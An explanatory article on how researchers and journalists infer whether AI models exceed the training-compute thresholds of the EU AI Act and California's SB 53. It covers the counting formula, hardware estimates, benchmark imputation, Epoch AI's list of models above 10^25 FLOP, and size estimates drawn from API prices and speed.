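# How outside analysts classify AI models under law from public information

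## Why do outsiders have to work out a model's legal status themselves?

Several laws impose duties once an AI model crosses a threshold, such as an amount of computation used in training, a level of ability or a number of users. The best-known examples are the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, and California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026. Both depend mostly on computation. The company that trained a model knows how much it used, or can work it out, but neither law requires it to tell the public. Researchers, campaign groups, lawyers and journalists who want to know whether a model falls under a rule therefore infer the answer from papers, test scores, prices, licences and whatever else the company has chosen to release.

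A language model is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in and produces text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. During training, software runs long stretches of text through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions of the next token. Developers do most of the training in one large run, called pre-training, which builds general abilities. They then refine the model in further stages, called post-training. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in all of these stages, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. People write the totals as powers of ten: 10^23 is a one followed by 23 zeros, 10^25 is a hundred times that, and 10^26 is ten times 10^25.

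Regulators favor training compute as a measure for practical reasons. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission, the EU's executive, reasons that compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. A single compute threshold can therefore account for both, and providers can estimate compute fairly easily. The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

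Working out a model's legal status is easy for its developer but much harder for outsiders, because many developers publish neither the parameter count nor the amount of training data. Even a published parameter count can mislead, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters, the active ones, for each token. Outsiders usually look in the model card or system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. Developers largely decide what to include in it, and they often leave out compute.

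### The European route, step by step

The AI Act imposes its duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider must first decide whether its model is a general-purpose AI model. The Act's definition depends on whether the model can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and sets no numerical threshold. The European Commission's guidelines add one. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. 10^23 FLOP is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

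This test is only an indication. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the category even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model falls inside it even below 10^23. The guidelines are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they show how the Commission will approach enforcement, which is probably what most companies want to know.

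General-purpose models with systemic risk belong to a stricter tier above the general category. Their providers must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The current rule for entry is on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, in a text consolidated on 27 July 2026 that includes that summer's amendments. A model belongs in the tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. It also belongs there if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because comparing a model with the most advanced ones is vague, classification mostly depends on a presumption that a model has high impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The amendments did not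 change that figure. The Commission says in its published FAQ that it does not expect providers of models below the threshold to notify it or meet the safety duties, unless it has designated their model.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Developers allocate computing resources before a large run begins, so the two weeks can start before the model exists. According to the guidelines, the notification includes the provider's own estimate of compute, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the provider reached it. This estimate is what outsiders are looking for. Some of the compute it counts leaves little public trace, such as compute used to generate artificial training data that is not publicly accessible.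 Article 52 does not require anyone to publish any of this information.

A provider whose model is over the threshold may submit arguments that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, but it must prove this. It can cite results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and the European Commission strongly advises it to add details such as architecture, parameter count and number of training examples. The provider's duties still apply after it submits the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the model leaves the systemic-risk tier on the day the provider learns of the decision. The Commission can reverse its decision if the facts change or the information turns out to have been wrong.

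Because of this right of rebuttal, an outside analyst could correctly estimate that a model's compute is well above 10^25 FLOP and still be wrong about its legal status, since Article 52 does not require anyone to publish the provider's arguments or the Commission's answer. The problem may grow with time, because the Commission does not regard "high impact" as a fixed level of ability and expects that level to rise as the best models improve. If the compute threshold stays the same, more providers will be able to argue plausibly that their model is well behind the best ones despite exceeding the threshold.

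The Commission can also designate a model as belonging to the tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It uses criteria in an annex to the Act that go beyond compute. The duties then begin when the provider learns of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission may also designate a model that was over the threshold but that its provider failed to notify. In that case the duties run from the moment the model met the condition, so failing to notify does not delay them. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had given the rules on designation criteria lower priority in its work for the year.

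### The official list

The only public part of this procedure is a list of systemic-risk models. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that the list is published and to keep it up to date, while protecting intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. The paragraph sets no deadline and does not specify what an entry must contain, so a list of names alone would seem to satisfy it.

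The exception for secrets could plausibly cover a compute figure, but it is harder to see how it could cover the name of a model already on public sale. It could more easily cover the name of an unreleased model. Providers have to notify before training ends, so a list that closely followed the notifications would reveal products before companies had announced them.

As of early December 2026, it is hard to establish whether the list exists. The European Commission's Article 52 page links to the guidelines but not to a list. The Commission's August notice, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), describes the extra duties for the most advanced models without naming any model they apply to. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission also would not comment on which model versions are available in the EU, according to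 Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), which cites the German news site heise.

Neither the article that creates the list nor the notice that opened enforcement leads a researcher to the list itself. The list may be on another official page, so the missing link is only weak evidence that it hasn't been published. But for most practical purposes, outside analysts have no official answer to check their estimates against.

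### California's two thresholds

Unlike the AI Act, which classifies models, SB 53 classifies developers. According to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), the law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The definition uses a compute threshold, so classification does not depend on whether the model is among the most capable. Because starting a training run is enough, a company can come under the statute before outsiders know about the run.

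California requires developers to publish more than the EU does. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and a large frontier developer must also publish a document on how it handles catastrophic risk. A company that publishes these documents under the statute has more or less classified itself. But the National Law Review lists the transparency report's contents as the release date, the kinds of output, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer, with no mention of compute. If a company publishes nothing, an outsider has to get the compute figure from somewhere else.

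Many more models will soon be near these thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and over 200 by the start of 2030. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would pass the lower European threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

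### Who does the classifying, and who relies on it

Epoch AI is the main source of compute estimates for individual models. The Midas Project, an American nonprofit that monitors AI companies, compares what developers do with what they have promised and what the law requires. Academic lawyers interpret statutory terms such as "model" and "placing on the market". Researchers on standards and measurement study the classification tests, sometimes at the regulator's invitation. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) ran a pool of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025. Their six reports, on matters such as compute thresholds and model categories, informed the Commission's guidelines.

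Companies that modify other companies' models probably have the most direct need to know a model's legal status. A company that alters someone else's general-purpose model can become a provider in its own right, and the European Commission's indicative test is whether the alteration took more than a third of the original model's training compute. The modifier often cannot know how much compute the original took. For modifiers who cannot estimate it either, the Commission set a fallback threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it is not. A modifier who does not know the original's status therefore cannot tell which threshold applies, and the two differ by a factor of a hundred.

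Compliance advisers also use outside estimates, sometimes with more confidence than the estimates justify. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance blog, wrote that Epoch AI's tracking had "turned a threshold into a list" and urged compliance teams at the leading laboratories to follow the database. This is odd advice for the laboratories, which know their own compute. The database is also not a list of the models the law covers. Epoch AI bases its projections on models that are publicly known and notable, for example because researchers cite them heavily or because they cost a great deal to train, whether or not they are on the EU market. Coverage drops quickly below the largest models. When Epoch AI made its projections, it counted at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, but considered only 156 of them notable. The gap should be smaller at 10^25 FLOP, since the largest models seldom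 go unnoticed. Even there, the database cannot show whether the Commission has accepted a rebuttal or designated a model on other grounds.

The regulator depends least on outside estimates, because it can require companies to provide information. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Outside estimates may still be useful to the Commission, because it can designate an unnotified model once it "becomes aware" of it, and a well-argued public estimate could bring a model to its attention. Before the Commission could compel answers, it could not count on companies to volunteer them. An official said in March that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, according to Bertuzzi (2026)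 in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*.

### Covered, dangerous or compliant

People who ask about a model's legal status may want to know whether the law covers it, whether it is dangerous, or whether its developer is obeying the law. These questions are easy to confuse, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

Whether the law covers a model and how dangerous the model is are different questions. A provider cannot leave the systemic-risk tier by pointing to its safeguards. In the European Commission's view, safety measures may make the risk acceptable, but the model still presents it, so a model in the tier is not necessarily unsafe to use. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP may have an alarming ability and still remain outside the tier until the Commission designates it, and a narrow scientific model may fall outside the general-purpose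 category however much harm someone could do with it. An analyst who shows that a model scores highly on a test of dangerous knowledge has therefore not shown that the provider had to notify the Commission.

Whether a covered model must comply yet depends mainly on when it reached the EU market and on what counts as one model. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats every version that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run as a single model, even if the provider markets the latest version as new. A product launched today may therefore still have until 2027 if it shares a pre-training run with a model that was on the market before the 2025 date. The Commission accepts that establishing this may require "non-public technical details about the training process".

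Outside researchers ran into this problem as soon as enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, was checking the summaries of training content that providers of general-purpose models must publish. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol. If OpenAI developed Sol from Luna, one summary is in theory enough. If Sol differs so much that it counts as a separate model, OpenAI must publish a second. The lab could establish that the summary was missing, but whether OpenAI had broken the rule depended on how it had trained Sol.

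## How is training compute worked out from papers and model cards?

To estimate a model's training compute, an outside analyst first checks the developer's technical report, model card and announcements. A few developers publish the total. Otherwise, the most useful facts are the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, the number and type of chips, and how long the chips ran. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its model database, describes three methods. An analyst can use the parameters and tokens to count the operations, use the chips and training time to estimate how many operations the hardware performed, or compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is public. Epoch AI prefers counting operations to working from hardware, and uses test scores when other details are scarce.

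### Counting operations

For most language models, counting the operations comes down to a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. The model first makes a prediction, called the forward pass. This takes one multiplication and one addition for almost every parameter, or about two operations per parameter. The backward pass then works out how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction. It takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, or four per parameter, which brings the total to six. If the developer ran the same data through the model several times, the analyst also multiplies by the number of times.

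Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024 with downloadable weights, is an easy case. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same figure. It is almost four times the EU's threshold for the systemic-risk tier and a bit more than a third of California's threshold of 10^26.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needs more care because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for any one token, and the rest cost no operations. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

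6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the European threshold. An analyst who used all 671 billion parameters would get about 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model well inside the systemic-risk tier. A model card that gives only the total number of parameters is therefore not enough to apply the formula to a mixture-of-experts model.

Anyone who can download a model's weights can count its parameters, but cannot tell from them how many tokens the developer used. An analyst can instead use the formula to work out how many tokens would take the model over the threshold. A model with 37 billion active parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 45 trillion tokens, and one with 405 billion reaches it after about 4 trillion. If the required number is far more than developers were using at the time, the model is probably below the threshold.

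The formula is a shortcut, and one of Epoch AI's examples shows where it can be inaccurate. The example uses the translation model from *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its developers trained it for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens in total. Going through the model layer by layer, Epoch AI counts about 3.1 × 10^8 operations per token for the forward pass. Multiplying by three to include the backward pass, and then by the number of tokens, gives about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut, applied to the model's 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is more than a third too high. Most of the difference comes from some 62 million parameters in tables that turn words into numbers, which the software looks up with almost no arithmetic. Such tables are a very small share of a model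 with hundreds of billions of parameters, so the shortcut works much better there. The shortcut also ignores part of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text the model handles at once.

A bigger problem for legal purposes is that the formula covers only the training run whose tokens the analyst knows about, usually pre-training. Epoch AI records the compute for fine-tuning, a form of post-training, in a separate column. The European Commission also counts post-training and some of the compute used to make artificial training data, so the formula's result is closer to a minimum than to the full legal figure. This doesn't matter for Llama 3.1 405B, because pre-training alone takes it over the European threshold. It probably doesn't matter for DeepSeek-V3 either, since DeepSeek would have had to use about twice as much compute on everything else as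 on pre-training to reach the threshold. But a model with a result of 8 or 9 × 10^24 could easily be over the threshold once the rest is added.

### Chips and training time

The hardware method needs no information about the model itself:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large runs at around 30 to 50%.

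ImageGPT, a model that OpenAI published in 2020, shows how the calculation goes. OpenAI wrote that it had trained one version, iGPT-L, for roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the equivalent of 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips running for one day. It did not specify the number format. Chips run faster when they work with less precise numbers, so the format affects the peak speed. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, since a large company was likely to be using them by 2020. In that format a V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI also assumed utilization of 30%:

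2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

One of these numbers comes from OpenAI, one comes from the chip's specifications and a guess about the number format, and the third, utilization, is an assumption. At 50% utilization, the result would be 1.35 × 10^22. For another model, MedBERT's developers didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's faster circuits, and Epoch AI estimates that these missing details could change the result by a factor of four. This is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can.

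Epoch AI doesn't adjust its compute totals for numerical precision, so a 16-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one. Two companies could therefore report the same number of FLOP for rather different amounts of useful work.

The hardware method is useful mainly because it can work on closed models, since a company can hide a parameter count much more easily than a data center. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite imagery of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, that training took between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and lasted between 90 and 165 days. Epoch AI used these ranges to estimate the cost of the run, but they can also be used to calculate compute. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. The result runs from about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, using the low ends of both ranges and 30% utilization, to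 about 7 × 10^26, using the high ends and 50%.

Combining the extremes in this way exaggerates the uncertainty, but the whole range is still above 6.4 × 10^25, the figure that Epoch AI's list of large models gives for GPT-4.5 based on test scores. Both methods put GPT-4.5 well over the European threshold. The disagreement matters a great deal for California's threshold of 10^26, because the estimate from test scores is below it and the hardware suggests that the model was probably above it.

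### Inferring compute from test scores

When a developer publishes neither set of facts, Epoch AI uses benchmark imputation, which relies on models trained with more compute tending to score higher. It collects benchmark scores for models whose compute it knows and for those whose compute it wants to estimate. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute among the known models. The curve is a sigmoid, which rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off near the maximum score. Epoch AI finds the unknown model's score on the curve and reads off the corresponding compute. It repeats this for every benchmark with a published score and takes the median of the estimates.

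Taking the median over many benchmarks makes sense because an S-curve is nearly flat at its ends. A model that scores near the top of a test might have used almost any large amount of compute, since one more correct answer changes the estimate a lot. A harder test on which the same model scores somewhere in the middle is much more informative.

The method also assumes that the unknown model uses compute about as efficiently as the models behind the curve. Training methods keep improving, so a newer model usually needs less compute to reach a given score, and a curve drawn from older models will overestimate its compute. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models in the exercise, because the estimate would probably have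 been too high. When Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Epoch AI also does not use imputation for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1. These models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so part of their score comes from computation done while answering. Training compute does not include that computation, so a curve fitted to ordinary models may not apply to them.

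Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 support this decision. They give each model's pretraining loss, which measures how well it predicts or compresses text before the later stages of training. A lower loss is better. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a developer trains a model by rewarding good results. The numbers appear in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on his article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a pretraining loss of about 0.904, and o3 has 0.902. But on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmarks, GPT-4o scores 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137.

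The losses suggest that o1's pre-training was about as good as GPT-4o's, and that most of o1's improvement came afterwards. An analyst who estimated training compute from these scores would instead conclude that o1 had used more than GPT-4.5 and far more than GPT-4o. The law also counts the compute used in reinforcement learning, but benchmark scores don't show how much that was. Most leading models now reason as o1 does, so analysts mostly can't use the method of last resort for them.

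### Epoch AI's list of models over 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI has used all three methods to compile a list of models that it believes passed 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. To find candidates, it reviewed recent releases from seven companies with enough chips to train at this scale: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. To catch models from lesser-known developers, it searched benchmarks and leaderboards for any model that scored at least as high as the weakest model it already placed over the threshold. It also checked leaderboards that focus on Chinese models, and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share model weights.

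*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) describes an earlier, wider search by Epoch AI for every model above 10^23 FLOP, with queries in 15 languages besides English. Searches on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, turned up many models that the researchers had not known about. They noted that such a search can still miss models, because a company may train a large one and never announce it. A company may also sell a chatbot without revealing whether the model inside is its own or OpenAI's, as Salesforce did with EinsteinGPT, so for a few products outsiders cannot tell whether there is a separate model to classify.

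The resulting list has 33 models. Sorted by the main evidence that Epoch AI gives for each, they look like this:

| Main evidence | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own compute figure | 1 | Inflection-2 |
| Parameters and amount of training data | 7 | Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B |
| Hardware and training time | 3 | GPT-4, Grok-2, Grok-3 |
| Benchmark scores, alone or with other evidence | 9 | Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, Mistral Large 2 |
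| Training cost | 2 | Mistral Large, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Comparison with other models' compute | 3 | Inflection-2.5, Claude Opus 4 |
| Performance and the developer's resources, with no compute figure | 8 | GPT-4.1, o1, Veo 3 |

Only eight of the 33 models, those in the first two groups, have compute estimates based on a published total or on the two inputs to the counting formula. The estimates for the other 25 are based on evidence that varies widely in quality.

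OpenAI has never published the training details of GPT-4, its 2023 model. Epoch AI used the hardware method to estimate 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the inputs are second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run. Estimates for other models can also be based on GPT-4's compute. The American start-up Inflection said that it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of that compute, or 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI set that result aside because Inflection-2.5 outperforms the earlier Inflection-2, for which the company had reported 10^25 FLOP. It assumed that the newer model had used at least as much. This is a fair guess, but better training methods could also explain the improvement. The legal status of both models is unclear in any case, because the Act's presumption applies only above 10^25 FLOP, and a figure rounded to exactly 10^25 could really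 be slightly higher or lower.

For Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, Epoch AI started with the cost of training. It divided that cost by the cloud provider Scaleway's hourly price for a chip to get the number of chip-hours, then used the hardware formula to convert chip-hours into compute. The result is 1.1 × 10^25 operations, only 10% above the threshold. If Mistral paid slightly more per hour than Scaleway's rate, it bought fewer chip-hours and the model falls below the threshold.

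The entry for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is based on even less information. Anthropic's comments suggested that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI converted this into a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and lists 3.4 × 10^25, near the middle on a logarithmic scale. The range extends from just above the European threshold to California's. The entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes mainly from benchmark scores, but a similar remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports it.

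Epoch AI gives no compute figure for GPT-4.1. It includes GPT-4.1 because the model performed better than GPT-4.5 and because OpenAI had more hardware by the time of its release. This is the weakest kind of argument on the list, because later models often do better with less compute. Epoch AI declined to impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro for that reason, and it has argued that GPT-5, a still later model, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had turned its attention to post-training. But GPT-4.1 could have passed 10^25 FLOP without matching GPT-4.5's compute. If GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth of that would have been enough. GPT-4.1 may well belong on the list, but the argument doesn't establish that it does, and Epoch AI labels the entry speculative.

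Video models raise the same difficulty because their developers rarely report results on common benchmarks. Epoch AI used Meta's Movie Gen as a reference point because Meta reported slightly less than 10^25 FLOP for it. People preferred the videos made by OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2, and both companies had plenty of chips, so Epoch AI put these models over the threshold. The Chinese video models Kling and Seedance also perform well, but Epoch AI thinks their developers probably had too few chips.

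Kling and Seedance are among 22 further models that Epoch AI believes are below 10^25 FLOP but cannot confidently rule out. For some, the estimate's uncertainty range includes the threshold. Others had no estimate but ranked high on a leaderboard and came from well-equipped developers. If all 22 were over the threshold, the total would rise from 33 to 55.

The number of models in the legal sense could also be lower than the number on the list. Epoch AI does not count variants and fine-tuned versions of a model separately, but it may still list separately some models that the European Commission would treat as one because they share a pre-training run. For example, the list has separate entries for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Anthropic's figures, as 机器之心 reports them, show the same pretraining loss for both, 0.279. One would expect identical losses if Anthropic had built both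 on the same pre-training run, though they do not prove that it did. If both do share a run, the Commission would count them as one model.

### The leading closed models of late 2026

The newest models on the list, such as Claude Opus 4 and Veo 3, date from spring 2025, although Epoch AI's wider database has since grown to over 3,700 models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reported that an average of roughly two new models passed the threshold each month in 2024. At that pace alone, the list would have about doubled by December 2026.

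A longer list would still lack the models that matter most. In the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released by xAI in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, looked at the leading models over time and found no compute figure from a company for any of them, and not even a crude outside estimate for almost all of those from the past year. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, a companion article for the research publication Our World in Data, adds that indirect estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more.

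Part of the reason is that developers' descriptions have become too vague to use in calculations. A company may write that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points, and Epoch AI notes that such statements fit a wide range of values. Imputation cannot supply the missing figures for reasoning models that are more efficient than any model on the curve.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and acknowledged that disclosing this would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. The statement covers post-training as well, according to backslashN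 (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread.

The statement gives an upper limit for most of the models but does not identify them. Vladimir Nesov, who makes his own estimates of training compute, pointed out in the same thread that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more. One model over 10^26 is enough to make its developer a frontier developer under SB 53, so the statement does not settle whether Anthropic is one. It also does not show whether any particular model is above the European threshold. IT之家 reports that McCandlish said lowering the American threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic has proposed, might bring more Claude models under regulation. This suggests that at least some of them used between 10^25 and 10^26.

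Nesov also revised his own estimate of the compute Anthropic used to train its Claude Opus 4 series. He thinks the statement probably covers versions 4.5 to 4.8. He had first guessed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, based on 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens. After the statement, he moved to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens, which gives about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in the counting formula. His estimate could fall by a factor of four with the same formula because he had to guess both inputs, partly from what it would cost Anthropic to run the model at the prices it charges.

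## What can prices, speed and answers reveal about a closed model?

Nesov's figures for Claude Opus 4 depend partly on the prices Anthropic charges, and similar evidence exists for almost every closed model. Anyone can look up what a model costs to use, time its answers and test it on obscure facts. Analysts have used all three methods to estimate undisclosed parameter counts. These estimates supply at most one of the two inputs to the counting formula, because they do not show how many tokens the developer used in training.

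### Why larger models cost more and answer more slowly

Developers sell access to closed models mainly through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to the model. Customers pay by the token. To generate a token, the developer's chips must read the model's parameters from memory. This takes longer for a larger model, and chips cost money by the hour, so each token costs more to generate.

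The developer can also trade speed against price. Chips normally process many customers' requests together in a batch, so they read each parameter once and use it for every request. A larger batch makes each token cheaper but slower to arrive. A big model can therefore be cheap and slow or fast and expensive, so a model that is both cheap and fast is probably small.

*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) applies this reasoning to GPT-4o, then one of the leading models. OpenAI was serving GPT-4o to each customer at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charging $10 per million output tokens. The older GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens a second and cost $30 per million. Erdil, then at Epoch AI, modeled the cost of running GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it on Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 per chip per hour. At GPT-4o's price, a chip has to generate 300,000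 tokens an hour to cover that $3, ignoring what customers pay for input. An eight-chip server would therefore need to serve five to seven customers at once, each at GPT-4o's full speed.

In Erdil's model, the original GPT-4 was much too large to do this comfortably. He concluded that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth the size of GPT-4. He assumed GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, so GPT-4o would have around 200 billion in total, and he warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. OpenAI has not published the size of either model.

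Erdil's estimate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's size depends heavily on the profit margin he assumed. Anthropic served the model at about 60 tokens a second for $15 per million output tokens. Erdil thought that a very well optimized system might run even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. He guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 400 billion parameters, mainly because he assumed that Anthropic charged well above cost. The same speed and price could therefore fit a model with 1.8 trillion parameters sold at cost or one with 400 billion sold well above cost.

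Strictly, this reasoning gives only a maximum size for the model. If the developer isn't selling at a loss, the price limits how much the model can cost to run, and so how large it can be. A high price doesn't establish a minimum size, because the developer may be charging a large markup. Price and speed are therefore better evidence that a model is too small to reach a legal compute threshold than that it is large enough.

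Even an estimate of a model's maximum size can be too low. A developer that subsidizes its prices to win customers may be running a larger model than analysts would infer from the price. It may also store the parameters in a less precise number format (quantization). Going from 16 bits per parameter to 8 halves the data that the chips must read, so a model twice as large can run at roughly the same speed. Outsiders usually cannot see the format, the batch size or the type of chip. An analyst who assumes H200s when the developer has moved to faster chips will underestimate the model's size.

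Better software also lowers the cost of running a model. The Information's *Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack, OpenAI Cuts Inference Costs in Half* (2026) described secret internal optimizations that cut OpenAI's cost of running models by more than half. An analyst who saw only a lower price could easily conclude that the model was smaller.

Prices have also been falling quickly across the industry. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of running standard benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. For leading models, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. To separate the causes, the paper looked at open-weight models, which any hosting company can offer, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. It attributed a factor of about three a year to better algorithms, including techniques that let a smaller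 model do the same work. The remaining factor of roughly two or three came from cheaper hardware and stronger competition, which don't change a model's size. A cost model from late 2024 that ignored even a factor of two a year would be off by a factor of four by now.

Speed is harder to change for commercial reasons than price, so it can sometimes show whether a price reflects a real cost. OpenAI charges double the normal input price for requests of more than 272,000 tokens to its GPT-5.6 models, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. Epoch AI measured how long models from both companies took to start answering as prompts grew. The delay for OpenAI's models grew faster than prompt length, while the Claude models behaved very differently. OpenAI's surcharge seems to match a real technical difference, but that difference is in how the models handle long texts and doesn't measure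 their size.

### The o3 price cut

In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80% while saying the model was unchanged, which is close to a natural experiment. Willison (2025), who maintains a price calculator for language models, recorded that input fell from $10 to $2 per million tokens and output from $40 to $8. In *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, staff member edwinarbus (2025) described o3 as the "same exact model—just cheaper" and credited improvements to the system that runs it. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, also ruled out a change of number format in a comment that Willison (2025) quoted the next day: "Not quantized. Weights are the same."

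When OpenAI cut o3's price by 80%, the model went from costing four times as much as GPT-4o to costing slightly less. An analyst who assumed that price is proportional to size would have made two very different estimates of o3's size, one before the cut and one after. The two models' pretraining losses, published in late 2026, are almost identical, which suggests that the lower price was a better guide to their relative size.

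Only OpenAI can confirm that it left the model unchanged, although a silent change would have annoyed its API customers. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the cut came from engineering and how much from a lower profit margin. The episode is still consistent with price setting a maximum, because a model cheap enough to sell at $8 was also cheap enough to sell at $40. The new price gave a tighter limit. But the episode also shows that the limit can be several times too high, so a single best estimate from price is much less reliable than a maximum.

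In *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti nevertheless tried to estimate model size from price alone. They used a public dataset of about 276 models, current to April 2026. For models of known size, they fitted a curve for each year relating parameter count to input-token price. The correlation between the two rose from 0.38 for 2024 models to 0.80 for 2026 models. Price may therefore be becoming a better indicator of size, though the researchers note that a maturing market or a different mix of models could also explain the change.

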